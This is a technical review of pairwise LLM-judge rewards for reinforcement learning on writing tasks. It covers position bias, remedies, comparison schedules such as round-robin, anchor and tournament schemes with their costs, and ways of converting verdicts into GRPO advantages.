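Training ended early because finding enough useful pairs became too slow. The researchers discarded any pair that the judge got right every time or wrong every time, because its judgments then all earned similar rewards, and late in training this removed more than 95% of the pairs. The final judge was right on 57.5% of test pairs from cultural and creative writing and 54.8% from everyday writing such as messages to friends. The scalar reward model, which had trained on far more data, reached 64.7% and 62.8%.

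Taking the majority of eight verdicts raised the judge's accuracy only slightly, from 57.5% to 59.2% on creative writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on everyday writing. Eight independent votes, each with a 57.5% chance of being right, would have reached about 66%, so most of the judge's errors must repeat from vote to vote. Using two votes per comparison to train the policy raised its score on the researchers' own writing test only from 3.84 to 3.86.

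### How often the order decides the winner

Xu and colleagues tested Rubric-ARM and four other judges on six benchmarks, with the answers in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with a random order for each pair. The most extreme result came from RRM-7B, a judge that reasons at length before deciding. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, its accuracy was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, so at least 46% of its verdicts changed between the two runs. Its average over both orders is 52.7%, barely better than guessing, but testing only the favorable order would have made it look fairly good.

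Across the six benchmarks, RRM-7B's accuracy varied by an average of 22.1 points with the order of the responses, compared with 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM's judge. Xu and colleagues credit the random order of responses in the judge's training. That may have helped, but an earlier rubric-based judge without the reinforcement learning stage already varied by only 2.5 points, so the rubrics or the earlier training data may explain much of the stability. A judge can also have the same accuracy in both orders while changing its verdicts, because swapping the responses may correct as many verdicts as it makes wrong.

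In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) counted how often a judge's verdict changed when the two texts were swapped. They used 200 school reading passages, which teachers had compared in pairs to decide which was easier for students, and 200 student essays with marks from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared the texts in both orders. The researchers sorted the pairs by how far apart people had placed the two texts, and measured order consistency, the share of pairs for which the verdict stayed the same after the swap. The table gives the results for the reading passages and shows how closely each judge's overall ranking matched the teachers' (1 is a perfect match).

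| Judge | Order consistency, closest quarter of pairs | Order consistency, most distant quarter | Match with teachers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

The direction of the bias depended on the task as well as the judge. When GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict after a swap, it had chosen the first text in 97% of cases for the reading passages but only 3% for the essays. A developer therefore can't measure position bias on one task and subtract the same amount to correct for it on another.

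### Close pairs in a ranking and in training

Brocai and Becker argue that most of these inconsistencies barely affect a ranking. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, where a gap in strength of Δ between two texts means that

$$\log P(\text{stronger wins}) - \log P(\text{weaker wins}) = \Delta$$

If two texts differ in estimated strength by 0.2, the stronger one should win 55% of the time, so a win for the weaker one gives little reason to change the estimates. If they differ by 3, the stronger one should win 95% of the time, and a win for the weaker one is strong evidence of an error. Over many comparisons, random errors on close pairs average out, but errors on distant pairs distort the ranking.

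They tested this in a simulation where every judge agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. Judges whose errors fell on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less accurately than judges whose errors were spread evenly. The six real judges showed a similar pattern. Across both collections, the accuracy of the ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with order consistency on distant pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on close pairs, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 12 data points. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the passage pairs overall, yet its ranking was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's.

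This is good evidence about ranking 200 varied texts, but errors on close pairs matter more in training. One reason is that most of the pairs the judge compares are close, because all the responses come from the same policy. OpenRS judges each pair in both orders and records "Same" when the verdicts contradict each other. On the benchmarks and in-house test sets, its main judge contradicted itself on between 6% and 21% of pairs. During reinforcement learning, the share started at about 30%, rose to 45% by step 70 and stayed there, so the order of the responses was deciding almost half of the comparisons. Jia and colleagues consider this reasonable, since responses from one policy resemble each other more than benchmark pairs do.

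Training also has fewer comparisons to average over than ranking does. A text in a set of 200 can be compared with 199 others, but a response in a group of eight can be compared with at most seven, or only one if the run uses an anchor. Finally, misordering two near-equal texts does more harm in training. It barely affects a ranking because their estimated strengths remain close, but GRPO scales even tiny differences up to full-sized advantages.

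A round-robin among eight stories could always put the story generated earlier first in the prompt. If the stories are nearly equal and the judge picks the first text, as Gemma-3-4B did on most close pairs, story 1 wins all seven of its comparisons, story 2 wins six, and story 8 wins none. The advantages then run from +1.53 to −1.53 and reflect only the order in which the policy generated the stories.

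Position bias is less dangerous than a bias toward long or confident answers. The policy doesn't control where its response appears in the judge's prompt, so it can't learn to exploit the bias. As long as position is unrelated to content, the false rewards tend to cancel over many groups, so they mainly slow training, especially late in the run. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and tasks get harder.

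### Remedies and what they cost

The available remedies differ mainly in what they do with a pair whose verdict changes after a swap.

| Remedy | Judge calls per pair | What happens to a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and average | 2 | It becomes a tie |
| Count only wins in both orders | 2 | It becomes a loss, or the pair drops out |
| Pick the order at random | 1 | It becomes a coin toss |
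| Reweight during judge training | 1 | It may remain, but the two positions win about equally often |
| Keep one order for the whole group, against an anchor | 1 | It moves all rewards in the group in the same direction |

The most direct way to control for answer order is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, which takes twice as many judge calls. When Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM for online reinforcement learning, they compared each response with a reference response from the same policy. A response earned 1 if it won in both orders, 0.5 if it won in one and 0 if it lost in both. A judge that always picks the first text therefore gives every response 0.5, so its bias produces no advantage.

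Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes false verdicts caused by answer order, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling close responses apart. Suppose the order decides 45% of comparisons, as it did late in OpenRS's training, and the judge is right on 80% of the rest. A single verdict in a random order is then right 66.5% of the time, because the order-dependent pairs are judged correctly only half the time. Judging both orders turns those pairs into ties. If errors on different pairs are independent, this leaves about as much random error in a response's average result as using the second call on a different opponent. The second order helps more when the judge is less consistent than this, and a second opponent helps more when it is more consistent. In a full round-robin, each response already faces every opponent, so the choice is between judging both orders and making no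 extra calls.

Some systems are stricter and accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. For one form of offline training, Xu and colleagues kept only the pairs that met this condition. This gives cleaner data, but it mostly discards pairs close in quality, so the policy learns mainly from obvious differences. OpenRS keeps a pair with contradictory verdicts as a tie and drops a prompt only when too many of its pairs end that way.

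Counting a contradictory pair of verdicts as a loss biases the reward downward. Writing-Zero treats repeated votes this way, giving a response +1 only if it beats the anchor in every vote and −1 otherwise. Suppose the same rule were applied to the two orders, with 45% of verdicts changing after a swap and the rest split equally between wins and losses. Then 27.5% of responses would get +1 and 72.5% would get −1, for an average of −0.45, even though the responses are as good as the anchor. GRPO would subtract this average, but Writing-Zero uses the +1 and −1 directly as advantages, so training would make most of the responses less likely. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent verdicts should count as −1 or 0, and this calculation favors 0.

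Picking the order at random takes no extra work and suits a round-robin, because each response's position is drawn again for every opponent. Reweighting, as in Writing-Zero, adds a little work while the judge is training and none afterward. Only developers who train their own judge can use it, and it balances the positions on the pairs used for training. GPT-5.4-mini had opposite position biases on passages and essays, which is a reason to measure the bias again on the policy's own responses.

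### One order for the whole group

A run that compares every response with the same anchor has another cheap option. Reflection's conversation training, which used a fixed outside answer for each prompt, has the structure that this option needs. The anchor stays in the same position for the whole group, so every response gains or loses from position bias in the same way. Let $q_i$ be the quality of response $i$, $q_a$ the quality of the anchor and $b$ the advantage of the position that the responses occupy. If the reward is simply the difference in quality plus this advantage, then

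$$r_i = q_i - q_a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_i - \bar r = q_i - \bar q$$

where the bars stand for group averages. Subtracting the mean removes the position bias along with the quality of the anchor, and the standard deviation doesn't change either. The advantages are exactly what an unbiased judge would have produced, with one call per response.

Choosing a random order for each response would keep $b$ from cancelling, because only some responses would get it. With an anchor, the order can vary between prompts but should stay the same within a group. The method also depends on subtracting the mean, so it would not work with Writing-Zero, which uses +1 and −1 directly.

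In practice the bias cancels only roughly, because rewards are bounded. If the reward is a probability of winning, the bias moves responses along an S-shaped curve, so their rewards change by different amounts. Take three responses with strengths one below, equal to and one above the anchor's. An unbiased judge gives them win probabilities of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If their position adds 1 to each strength, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, and the advantages −1.30, +0.17 and +1.13. The ranking stays the same, but the bias gives the middle response a small positive advantage. A scale of five verdicts has the same problem at its ends, since a response that the judge already strongly favors can't score any higher.

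Position bias distorts plain win/loss rewards more. A strong bias can make all eight responses beat the anchor, which leaves every advantage at zero. If one loses by chance, it gets an advantage of −2.65 while the other seven get +0.38. Brocai and Becker found that the bias also depends on the gap in quality, so responses close to the anchor receive most of the shift and clearly better or worse ones receive little. An anchor about as good as the responses keeps rewards away from the ends of the scale, but it also produces the close pairs that position affects most. The remedy therefore needs testing on a sample of groups, judged with the anchor in each position, to see whether the advantages stay roughly the same.

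### Order effects in absolute scoring

Returning to absolute scores doesn't completely remove order effects. A prompt for absolute scoring often lists the possible scores with a description of each, like a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score single responses while they rearranged this list. With five scores, they used ten arrangements in which each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also changed the results.

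Changing how the options were ordered changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. GRPO would cancel a shift that moved every response's score by the same amount, much as it does with an anchor in a fixed position, but such a shift would not change which response scores highest. Some of the changes may only reflect ties, which are common when a judge gives whole-number scores, but a tie broken by the order of the options still gives the policy a false signal.

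Averaging scores over several random arrangements of the options reduces the bias. This improved agreement with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges, for which three arrangements gave about two thirds of the benefit of ten. Xu and colleagues found that random arrangements worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones, so a developer who already scores each response several times to reduce noise can shuffle the options each time without running the judge more often.

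## Choosing which answers to compare, and what it costs

Eight responses make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. A schedule determines which pairs the judge compares, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls under any schedule. Schedules that skip most pairs need fewer calls but can miss differences that a full round-robin would find. The example below uses eight travel plans, A to H, ordered from best to worst, to show what each schedule misses. It assumes at first that the judge always picks the better plan.

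### Eight plans under each schedule

A round-robin gives a complete ranking of the eight answers. No comparison depends on the result of another, so all 28 calls can run at the same time. A single mistake by the judge changes only two win rates, by one seventh each.

Of the schedules that Zhang and colleagues tested for ArenaRL, the one with the fewest comparisons uses seven, one between an anchor plan and each of the other seven plans in the group. The policy writes the anchor by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token, and samples the other plans with more randomness. The judge scores both plans in each comparison, and the final ranking uses the seven plans' scores and the anchor's average score. Comparing all seven with the same anchor makes their scores easier to compare, but the judge may miss small differences between them.

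The random anchor that Jia and colleagues used in Writing-Zero also takes seven comparisons, but only wins and losses count. If the anchor is D, the results show that A, B and C are better than D and E, F, G and H are worse. That settles 19 of the 28 pairs: the seven that include D and the 12 that match one of the top three with one of the bottom four. If the anchor is A or H, the other seven plans all get the same result, so the comparisons settle only seven pairs. The average over the eight possible anchors is 14 pairs, or half. The advantage of drawing the anchor from the group is that it improves along with the policy.

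Seeded single elimination starts with seven comparisons against the greedy anchor, which produce a provisional ranking. A knockout bracket then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the seventh, and so on. Four quarterfinals, two semifinals and a final add seven comparisons, for a total of 14. The champion ranks first and the losing finalist second. The losing semifinalists take places three and four, and the quarterfinal losers five to eight, with average scores from earlier comparisons deciding the order within each tier.

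Seeding matters because a random draw can eliminate good plans early. B, the second-best plan, would meet A in the first round in one draw out of seven and in the semifinal in two out of seven, so even a perfect judge would eliminate B before the final three times in seven. A correctly seeded bracket keeps A and B apart until the final. Seeding gives less protection against the judge's mistakes. If the judge is right in 80% of matches, A wins all three of its matches only 51% of the time, and 20% of the time it loses its first match and finishes in the bottom half.

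In double elimination, a plan that loses once moves to a second bracket and drops out if it loses again. If the judge is right 80% of the time, A loses its first two matches only 4% of the time. Seven plans must each lose twice, which takes 14 comparisons, or 15 if the champion also loses once. To keep the number of comparisons close to that of the seeded bracket, Zhang and colleagues skipped the seeding phase and drew the first round at random.

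A Swiss-system tournament eliminates no plans. In each round, the judge compares plans with the same win-loss record. With eight plans, three rounds take 12 comparisons and leave one plan with three wins, three with two, three with one and one with none. The Buchholz score, which adds up the wins of a plan's opponents, breaks ties.

In Tournament-GRPO, Yang and colleagues run several short knockout tournaments, shuffling the plans before each one, and add up the points. In the simpler version, the judge compares two plans at a time, and the winner gets a point and advances. With eight plans, each tournament takes seven calls and leaves one plan with three points, one with two, two with one and four with none. Shuffling changes the opponents, so a good plan that meets a better one in the first round of one tournament may still reach the final of the next.

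In the other version, the judge reads four plans at once and picks two winners. Two calls reduce eight plans to four, a third call reduces them to two, and the tournament stops. This version uses fewer calls, but the judge reads four plans in each, so one repeat involves 12 readings of a plan, compared with 14 in the version with pairs.

| Schedule | Calls for 8 responses (both orders) | Calls for 16 responses (both orders) | Rounds in sequence, for 8 and 16 |
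|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor from the group | 7 (14) | 15 (30) | 1 and 1 |
| Swiss system | 12 (24) | 32 (64) | 3 and 4 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 (28) | 30 (60) | 4 and 5 |
| Double elimination, unbeaten champion | 14 (28) | 30 (60) | 6 and 8 |
| Round-robin | 28 (56) | 120 (240) | 1 and 1 |
| Tournament-GRPO with pairs, per repeat | 7 (14) | 15 (30) | 3 and 4 |
| Tournament-GRPO with groups of four, per repeat | 3 | 7 | 2 and 3 |

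Eight plans can be ranked in 40,320 orders, but 15 win-or-lose verdicts can distinguish at most 32,768 of them. Any schedule with fewer than 16 verdicts must therefore leave some places undecided or settle them another way, as ArenaRL does with the judge's scores. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the initial pairings alone can decide which plan wins a bracket.

### Five schedules on the same task

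Zhang and colleagues trained the same travel-planning model with five of these schedules, using groups of eight, and tested the results on Open-Travel, a set of 250 requests of five kinds. Two judges compared each plan with one from a strong commercial model. The win rate is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the trained model won. The last two columns separate requests for places near a given location from the other four kinds.

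| Schedule | Comparisons | Mean win rate | Nearby places | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded bracket nearly matches the round-robin with half as many comparisons. The average win rates support this, but the differences between schedules come almost entirely from the searches for nearby places, which make up only 50 of the 250 requests. On the other four kinds of request, seven comparisons worked as well as 28. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is more than the gap between the anchor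 and the round-robin. All five schedules clearly improved the model, but the test doesn't show which is best. It also measured how well the trained models planned trips, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately each schedule ranked the plans during training.

Group size made a bigger difference. With the seeded bracket, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded bracket among 16 plans takes 30 comparisons, about as many as a round-robin among eight, which produced a win rate of 32.9%. The policy had to write twice as many plans for the bracket, so the total compute was not equal. Still, if generating plans takes little compute, a budget of about 30 comparisons per prompt seems better used on a larger group than on a complete ranking of a small one.

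### Judge calls and training time

The number of judge calls can be a poor guide to how long a run takes. Yang and colleagues reported both judge calls and training time for research reports, using groups of eight and the pairwise version of their tournament. The scores are from the benchmark after the first pass through the training data.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Benchmark score |
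|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 39.0 |
| Tournament, one repeat | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 |
| Tournament, two repeats | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 |
| Tournament, three repeats | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 |
| Tournament, four repeats | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 |

One repeat used fewer calls than absolute scoring but took five times as long. The contrast is actually greater, because eight calls is too low a count for absolute scoring. Three of the five methods scored each criterion in a separate call, and each prompt had five to seven criteria, so those methods needed 40 to 56 calls. The average over all five methods is between 27 and 37 calls, about as many as the round-robin made, yet the absolute-scoring runs finished in 11.5 hours.

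Each additional repeat added only three to five hours. Projecting this trend back to zero repeats leaves about 55 hours that don't depend on the number of calls. Yang and colleagues don't explain them. Waiting for each knockout round to finish is an unlikely cause, since the round-robin has no such rounds and took the longest. Reading two reports per call doesn't explain the hours either, because one repeat involves only 14 readings.

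Policies trained on comparisons may have written longer reports or searched the web more, which would make every training step take longer no matter how many repeats the judge made. The settings allowed this, with limits of 18,000 tokens and eight turns per response. Slower code for running comparisons or a busier server could also explain the pattern. Future tests can identify the cause by timing generation, judging and model updates separately.

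The table is also little help in choosing the number of repeats. Three repeats did best after the first pass, but after the second pass the model trained with three fell to 47.8, while the one trained with four rose to 55.0. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so chance may explain much of this. Repeating the test would take a lot of computing time, since a full training run took between 1,696 and 3,648 GPU-hours depending on the tournament settings, or 9 to 19 days on their eight GPUs.

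### Placing new answers in a ranked list

All the schedules above discard their verdicts after one update. *RankBuffer* instead keeps a short ranked list of earlier responses to each prompt and places new responses against it. The list starts with four responses ordered from worst to best, so a new response can go in one of five positions: below the worst, above the best, or in one of the three gaps between neighbors. For each new response, the judge reads the whole list and picks the position. The eight calls, one per new response, can run at the same time.

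If several responses land in the same position, one more call ranks them against each other. With eight responses and five positions, between one and four positions will hold more than one response, so a group needs nine to 12 calls at the start. Combining the positions with these local rankings gives a complete order.

The list changes as training goes on. A response that lands below the worst entry or above the best can extend the list at that end. When three or more responses land in the same inner gap, a middle one becomes a new entry. An inner entry drops out if no new responses land next to it for three consecutive passes through the training prompts. Over four passes, the average list grew from four entries to about 7.5, with many of the new entries at the top.

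*RankBuffer* also compares several of these methods with the same policy, judge and number of training steps. Each method's score is its average across four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls | Judge tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores with GRPO | 53.1 | 31,000 | 25 million |
| Tournament-GRPO, three repeats | 56.8 | 84,000 | 157 million |
| Round-robin | 56.4 | 103,000 | 188 million |
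| ArenaRL's seeded bracket, both orders | 57.5 | 101,000 | 155 million |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 | 89 million |
| RankBuffer, policy's own first answers, fixed list | 56.5 | 28,000 | 61 million |

The methods that ranked responses beat absolute scores by three to four points but differed little from each other. A second round-robin method in the same test converted its results into rewards differently and reached 57.7, which was 1.3 points from the other round-robin run. That gap is bigger than the gap between any two ranking methods in the table. The lead over absolute scores is also somewhat uncertain, because the same model judged the responses during training and graded the benchmarks.

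RankBuffer made only about 17% more calls than absolute scoring, but it used 3.5 times as many tokens because every placement call includes the whole list. It still used less than half as many tokens as the round-robin.

The token counts also give some support to the conjecture about longer responses. A round-robin call used 2.3 times as many tokens as a call that scored one response. A second response of the same length should less than double the total, since the prompt and criteria appear only once. So the policy trained on comparisons was probably writing longer answers, although differences in the judge's instructions may have contributed. ArenaRL's calls used only 1.9 times as many tokens, however, so the evidence is mixed.

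Placement works only if the judge is given the text of the listed responses. When it was given only their labels in order, the AlpacaEval 2 result fell from 82.8 to 51.9. The local rankings also matter, since treating responses in the same position as ties lowered the average score by 2.9 points, though it saved about a sixth of the tokens.

A ranked list is most useful when training repeats the same prompts. The test went through the same 1,000 prompts four times, but a run that uses every prompt only once would have no earlier responses to reuse and would need lists from elsewhere. The main version took the first four entries in its list from Nectar, a public dataset with ranked answers to each prompt. The version in the last row of the table needs no such dataset. The judge ranks the policy's own answers during the first pass, and the list then stays fixed. Updating the list during training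 raised the average by 2.3 points when the list started with Nectar's answers but lowered the average by 1.2 points when the list started with the policy's own.

### Learning from pairs and scoring one at a time

The judge can also learn from comparisons during its own training and then score each response separately, which brings the number of judge calls back to one per response. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge on recorded preferences, so no one had to provide numerical grades.

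Suppose people preferred one answer to another. The judge evaluates each answer four times without seeing the other, writing a critique and a score out of ten each time. It gives the preferred answer 7, 8, 6 and 7, and the rejected one 5, 6, 7 and 6. An evaluation of the preferred answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. That average is 6, so the 7, 8 and 7 earn +1 and the 6 earns −1. An evaluation of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the preferred answer's average, and −1 otherwise. That average is 7, so the 5, 6 and 6 earn +1 and the 7 earns −1. Reinforcement learning then makes the evaluations that earned +1 more likely. After many such pairs, the judge tends to give better answers higher scores even though it never sees two answers together.

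In this scheme, an evaluation whose score falls on the correct side earns the same reward regardless of the margin. When Song and colleagues rewarded wider gaps instead, the scores moved toward the extremes and training collapsed. Bai and colleagues capped the reward for their image judge because of the same problem. Their judge evaluates each of two images eight times, and their method compares each score with the other image's average.

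IRPM shortened training by scoring responses one at a time. For a group of eight, it needs eight scores per prompt, while RRM, a pairwise judge, compares each response with four others, for 32 comparisons. Song and colleagues measured training times for IRPM and another pairwise judge, RM-R1. The IRPM judge took longer to train, at 82 hours compared with 60, but training the policy then took 47 hours instead of 108, so the total fell from 168 hours to 129. A second policy run with the same judge would save another 61 hours. A scalar reward model took 59 hours in total, but it writes no critique.

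The policies trained with IRPM did at least as well. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than with RRM. With four scores per response, which took about as much compute as the pairwise judges, accuracy reached 56.6%, also beating RM-R1. But these were exam questions with correct answers, and the results may not carry over to eight competent short stories, where the differences are smaller. Song and colleagues left pairs with only a slight preference out of the judge's training data, which improved its accuracy on benchmarks but meant less training on close calls. The judge still gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of benchmark pairs, though averaging two scores per response reduced this to 2.3%.

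Bai and colleagues provide some evidence on whether scores from such a judge bunch together during training. They trained one image editor with their judge and another with EditScore, a judge eight times as large. After 300 steps, the spread of scores within a group had fallen by 15% with their judge and 51% with EditScore. However, the two trained editors were about equally good, scoring 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark, and a wider spread helps only if the extra differences reflect quality.

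### Matching the schedule to the run

For a group of four responses, a round-robin takes six comparisons. A seeded bracket also takes six, three for the seeding and three for the matches, but gives a less complete ranking. For eight responses, the round-robin takes twice as many comparisons as the bracket, which may be acceptable if the judge is cheap to run. For 16, it takes four times as many, and the evidence that the extra comparisons are worthwhile is weak.

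When responses are long, the cost depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of calls. The table shows the cost of reading 10,000 groups of eight reports if every report has 10,000 tokens and the judge costs one dollar per million tokens read. It leaves out the prompts, the criteria and the judge's own output.

| Method | Reports read per group | Cost for 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
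| Absolute scores, one per report | 8 | $800 |
| Anchor from the group | 14 | $1,400 |
| Seeded single elimination | 28 | $2,800 |
| Round-robin | 56 | $5,600 |

Judging both orders doubles the last three figures. RankBuffer would need at least 40 readings just to place eight reports in a list of four, and more than 60 once the list had grown to seven. At that point, if the listed reports are as long as the new ones, it would require more reading than a single-order round-robin, and each call would contain 80,000 tokens of reports. The researchers tested it only with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. RankBuffer therefore suits chat replies and short pieces of writing better than research reports or long records of an agent's work.

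When the judge is expensive, comparing responses with an anchor is a sensible first choice. Judging each pair in one order is usually enough if the anchor stays in the same position for the whole group and training subtracts the group's mean reward. A group of eight then takes seven calls, compared with 28 for a seeded bracket judged in both orders. The bracket's extra calls are worthwhile only if its ranking agrees better with people's rankings of the same responses. A developer who plans several training runs on similar tasks can also consider training a judge that scores responses separately, since the cost of training it is spread over all the runs.

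The cost of judging matters less when responses are expensive to generate, as with an agent that makes dozens of tool calls. A round-robin may then add little to the total, and enlarging the group to get more from the judge could cost more than it saves. Waiting time can still matter. For a group of eight, if each judge call takes 30 seconds and enough calls can run at once, a single-order round-robin adds 30 seconds to a training step, a seeded bracket adds two minutes, and double elimination adds three.

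## Turning wins and losses into advantages

The training code has to turn the judge's verdicts into one advantage per response. Suppose that in a round-robin among four lighthouse stories, A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Published methods convert this result into rewards in at least six ways. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes many of the differences between the six sets of rewards.

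### Six conversions of one result

The win rate of response $i$ in a group of $N$ is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} o_{ij}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ beats $j$ and 0 if it loses. As in the first lighthouse example, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and the advantages +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

The Copeland score, which comes from voting theory, is wins minus losses: 3, 1, −1 and −3. It is the win rate stretched and shifted, so the two give identical advantages after GRPO's scaling. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes its reward as Copeland-style but computes a win rate.

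In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues keep only the final ranking. The best response has rank 0, and the reward is

$$r_i = 1-\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

This again gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The two methods differ when responses win equally often, because ranks are always evenly spaced. Ranking therefore gives every group of four the same four advantages, and only which response gets which advantage changes.

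Fitting the Bradley–Terry model takes more care because A never lost. Raising A's strength always makes the record more probable, so the best fit puts A infinitely far above the rest. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a penalty on large strengths. With that penalty and full credit for each win, the strengths are 1.16, 0.37, −0.37 and −1.16. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which rates whole models, uses a much weaker penalty that would give 3.80, 1.19, −1.19 and −3.80, or Elo ratings of about 2,160, 1,710, 1,290 and 840 by the formula $1500 + (400/\ln 10)\,s$. The gap between A and D more than triples although the verdicts are the same, so its size depends more on the penalty than on the stories. GRPO's scaling removes nearly all of this difference too.

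In a full round-robin, the fitted strengths depend only on how many comparisons each response won, so the model adds little to the win rate. The model is more useful when the schedule skips pairs. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, and the judge compares no other pairs. B and C then both have a win rate of one half, but with Zhou and colleagues' penalty, the fit gives B a strength of 0.14 and C −0.14, because B's only loss was to a stronger opponent than C's.

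Yang and colleagues use knockout points in Tournament-GRPO, which give a different pattern. With four stories there are two semifinals and a final, and each win earns a point. If A and B are in different semifinals, A gets two points, B one, and C and D none. A random draw puts A and B in the same semifinal one time in three, and then C gets the single point instead of B. Yang and colleagues rescale the points so that the lowest total in the group becomes 0 and the highest 1 (min-max scaling).

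| Conversion | Values for A, B, C, D | Advantages after GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Copeland score | 3, 1, −1, −3 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Bradley–Terry, strong penalty | 1.16, 0.37, −0.37, −1.16 | +1.35, +0.43, −0.43, −1.35 |
| Elo, weak penalty | 2,160, 1,710, 1,290, 840 | +1.35, +0.42, −0.42, −1.35 |
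| Knockout points, one tournament | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| Knockout points, average of many tournaments | 1, 0.33, 0.17, 0 | +1.65, −0.11, −0.55, −0.99 |

The last row shows a side effect of repeating a knockout. The champion gets so many points that B, the second-best story, falls below the group's average, so training makes B slightly less likely. This may suit a builder who wants to reward only the best response, but a round-robin would have made B more likely.

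### Plus or minus one against a reference

Writing-Zero skips GRPO's scaling. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), uses the result of each response's comparison with the randomly chosen reference directly as the advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } i \text{ outscores the reference in every vote}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Jia and colleagues compare the reference with every response in the group, including itself. A response can't outscore itself, so by this formula the reference always gets −1. A filter then drops the prompt if the results are too lopsided, meaning the absolute value of their average exceeds 0.6.

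| Reference | A | B | C | D | Size of the average | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Dropped |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | Kept |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Kept |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | Kept |

The advantages average +1, +1/3, −1/3 and −1 over the three references that pass the filter. These are proportional to the Copeland scores, so on average BRPO updates the policy in the same direction as a full round-robin would. A single step is coarser, since B and D both get −1 when B is the reference.

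Jia and colleagues argue by symmetry that BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero and therefore need no normalization. If A beats B, A gets +1 when B is the reference, and B gets −1 when A is. Both references are equally likely, so the two results cancel. But the reference itself always gets −1, and no +1 offsets this. Before the filter, the average advantage is therefore −1/N, or −0.25 in the example. The filter happens to bring the average back to zero here, because it drops the case with four losses, and four wins can't occur.

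Ties are a more serious problem. Counting them as losses lowers the average advantage, just as it does for verdicts that change with the order of the responses. A constant offset doesn't change the expected direction of an update, because lowering the probability of some responses raises that of others, but it does make each update noisier, because the update uses only a few samples. Counting ties as losses also gives a response as good as the reference the same −1 as a much worse one, and correcting the average wouldn't fix this. Giving ties an advantage of 0 avoids both problems.

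### What the conversions discard

Suppose the true quality of stories A, B, C and D is 9, 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 out of ten. Accurate absolute scores would give advantages of +1.73, −0.52, −0.58 and −0.63, so training would encourage A and discourage the other three. A round-robin with one verdict per pair gives B an advantage of +0.45, because it counts B's tiny leads over C and D as full wins. The Bradley–Terry model could estimate the size of the gaps only if the judge compared each pair many times and close pairs produced mixed results.

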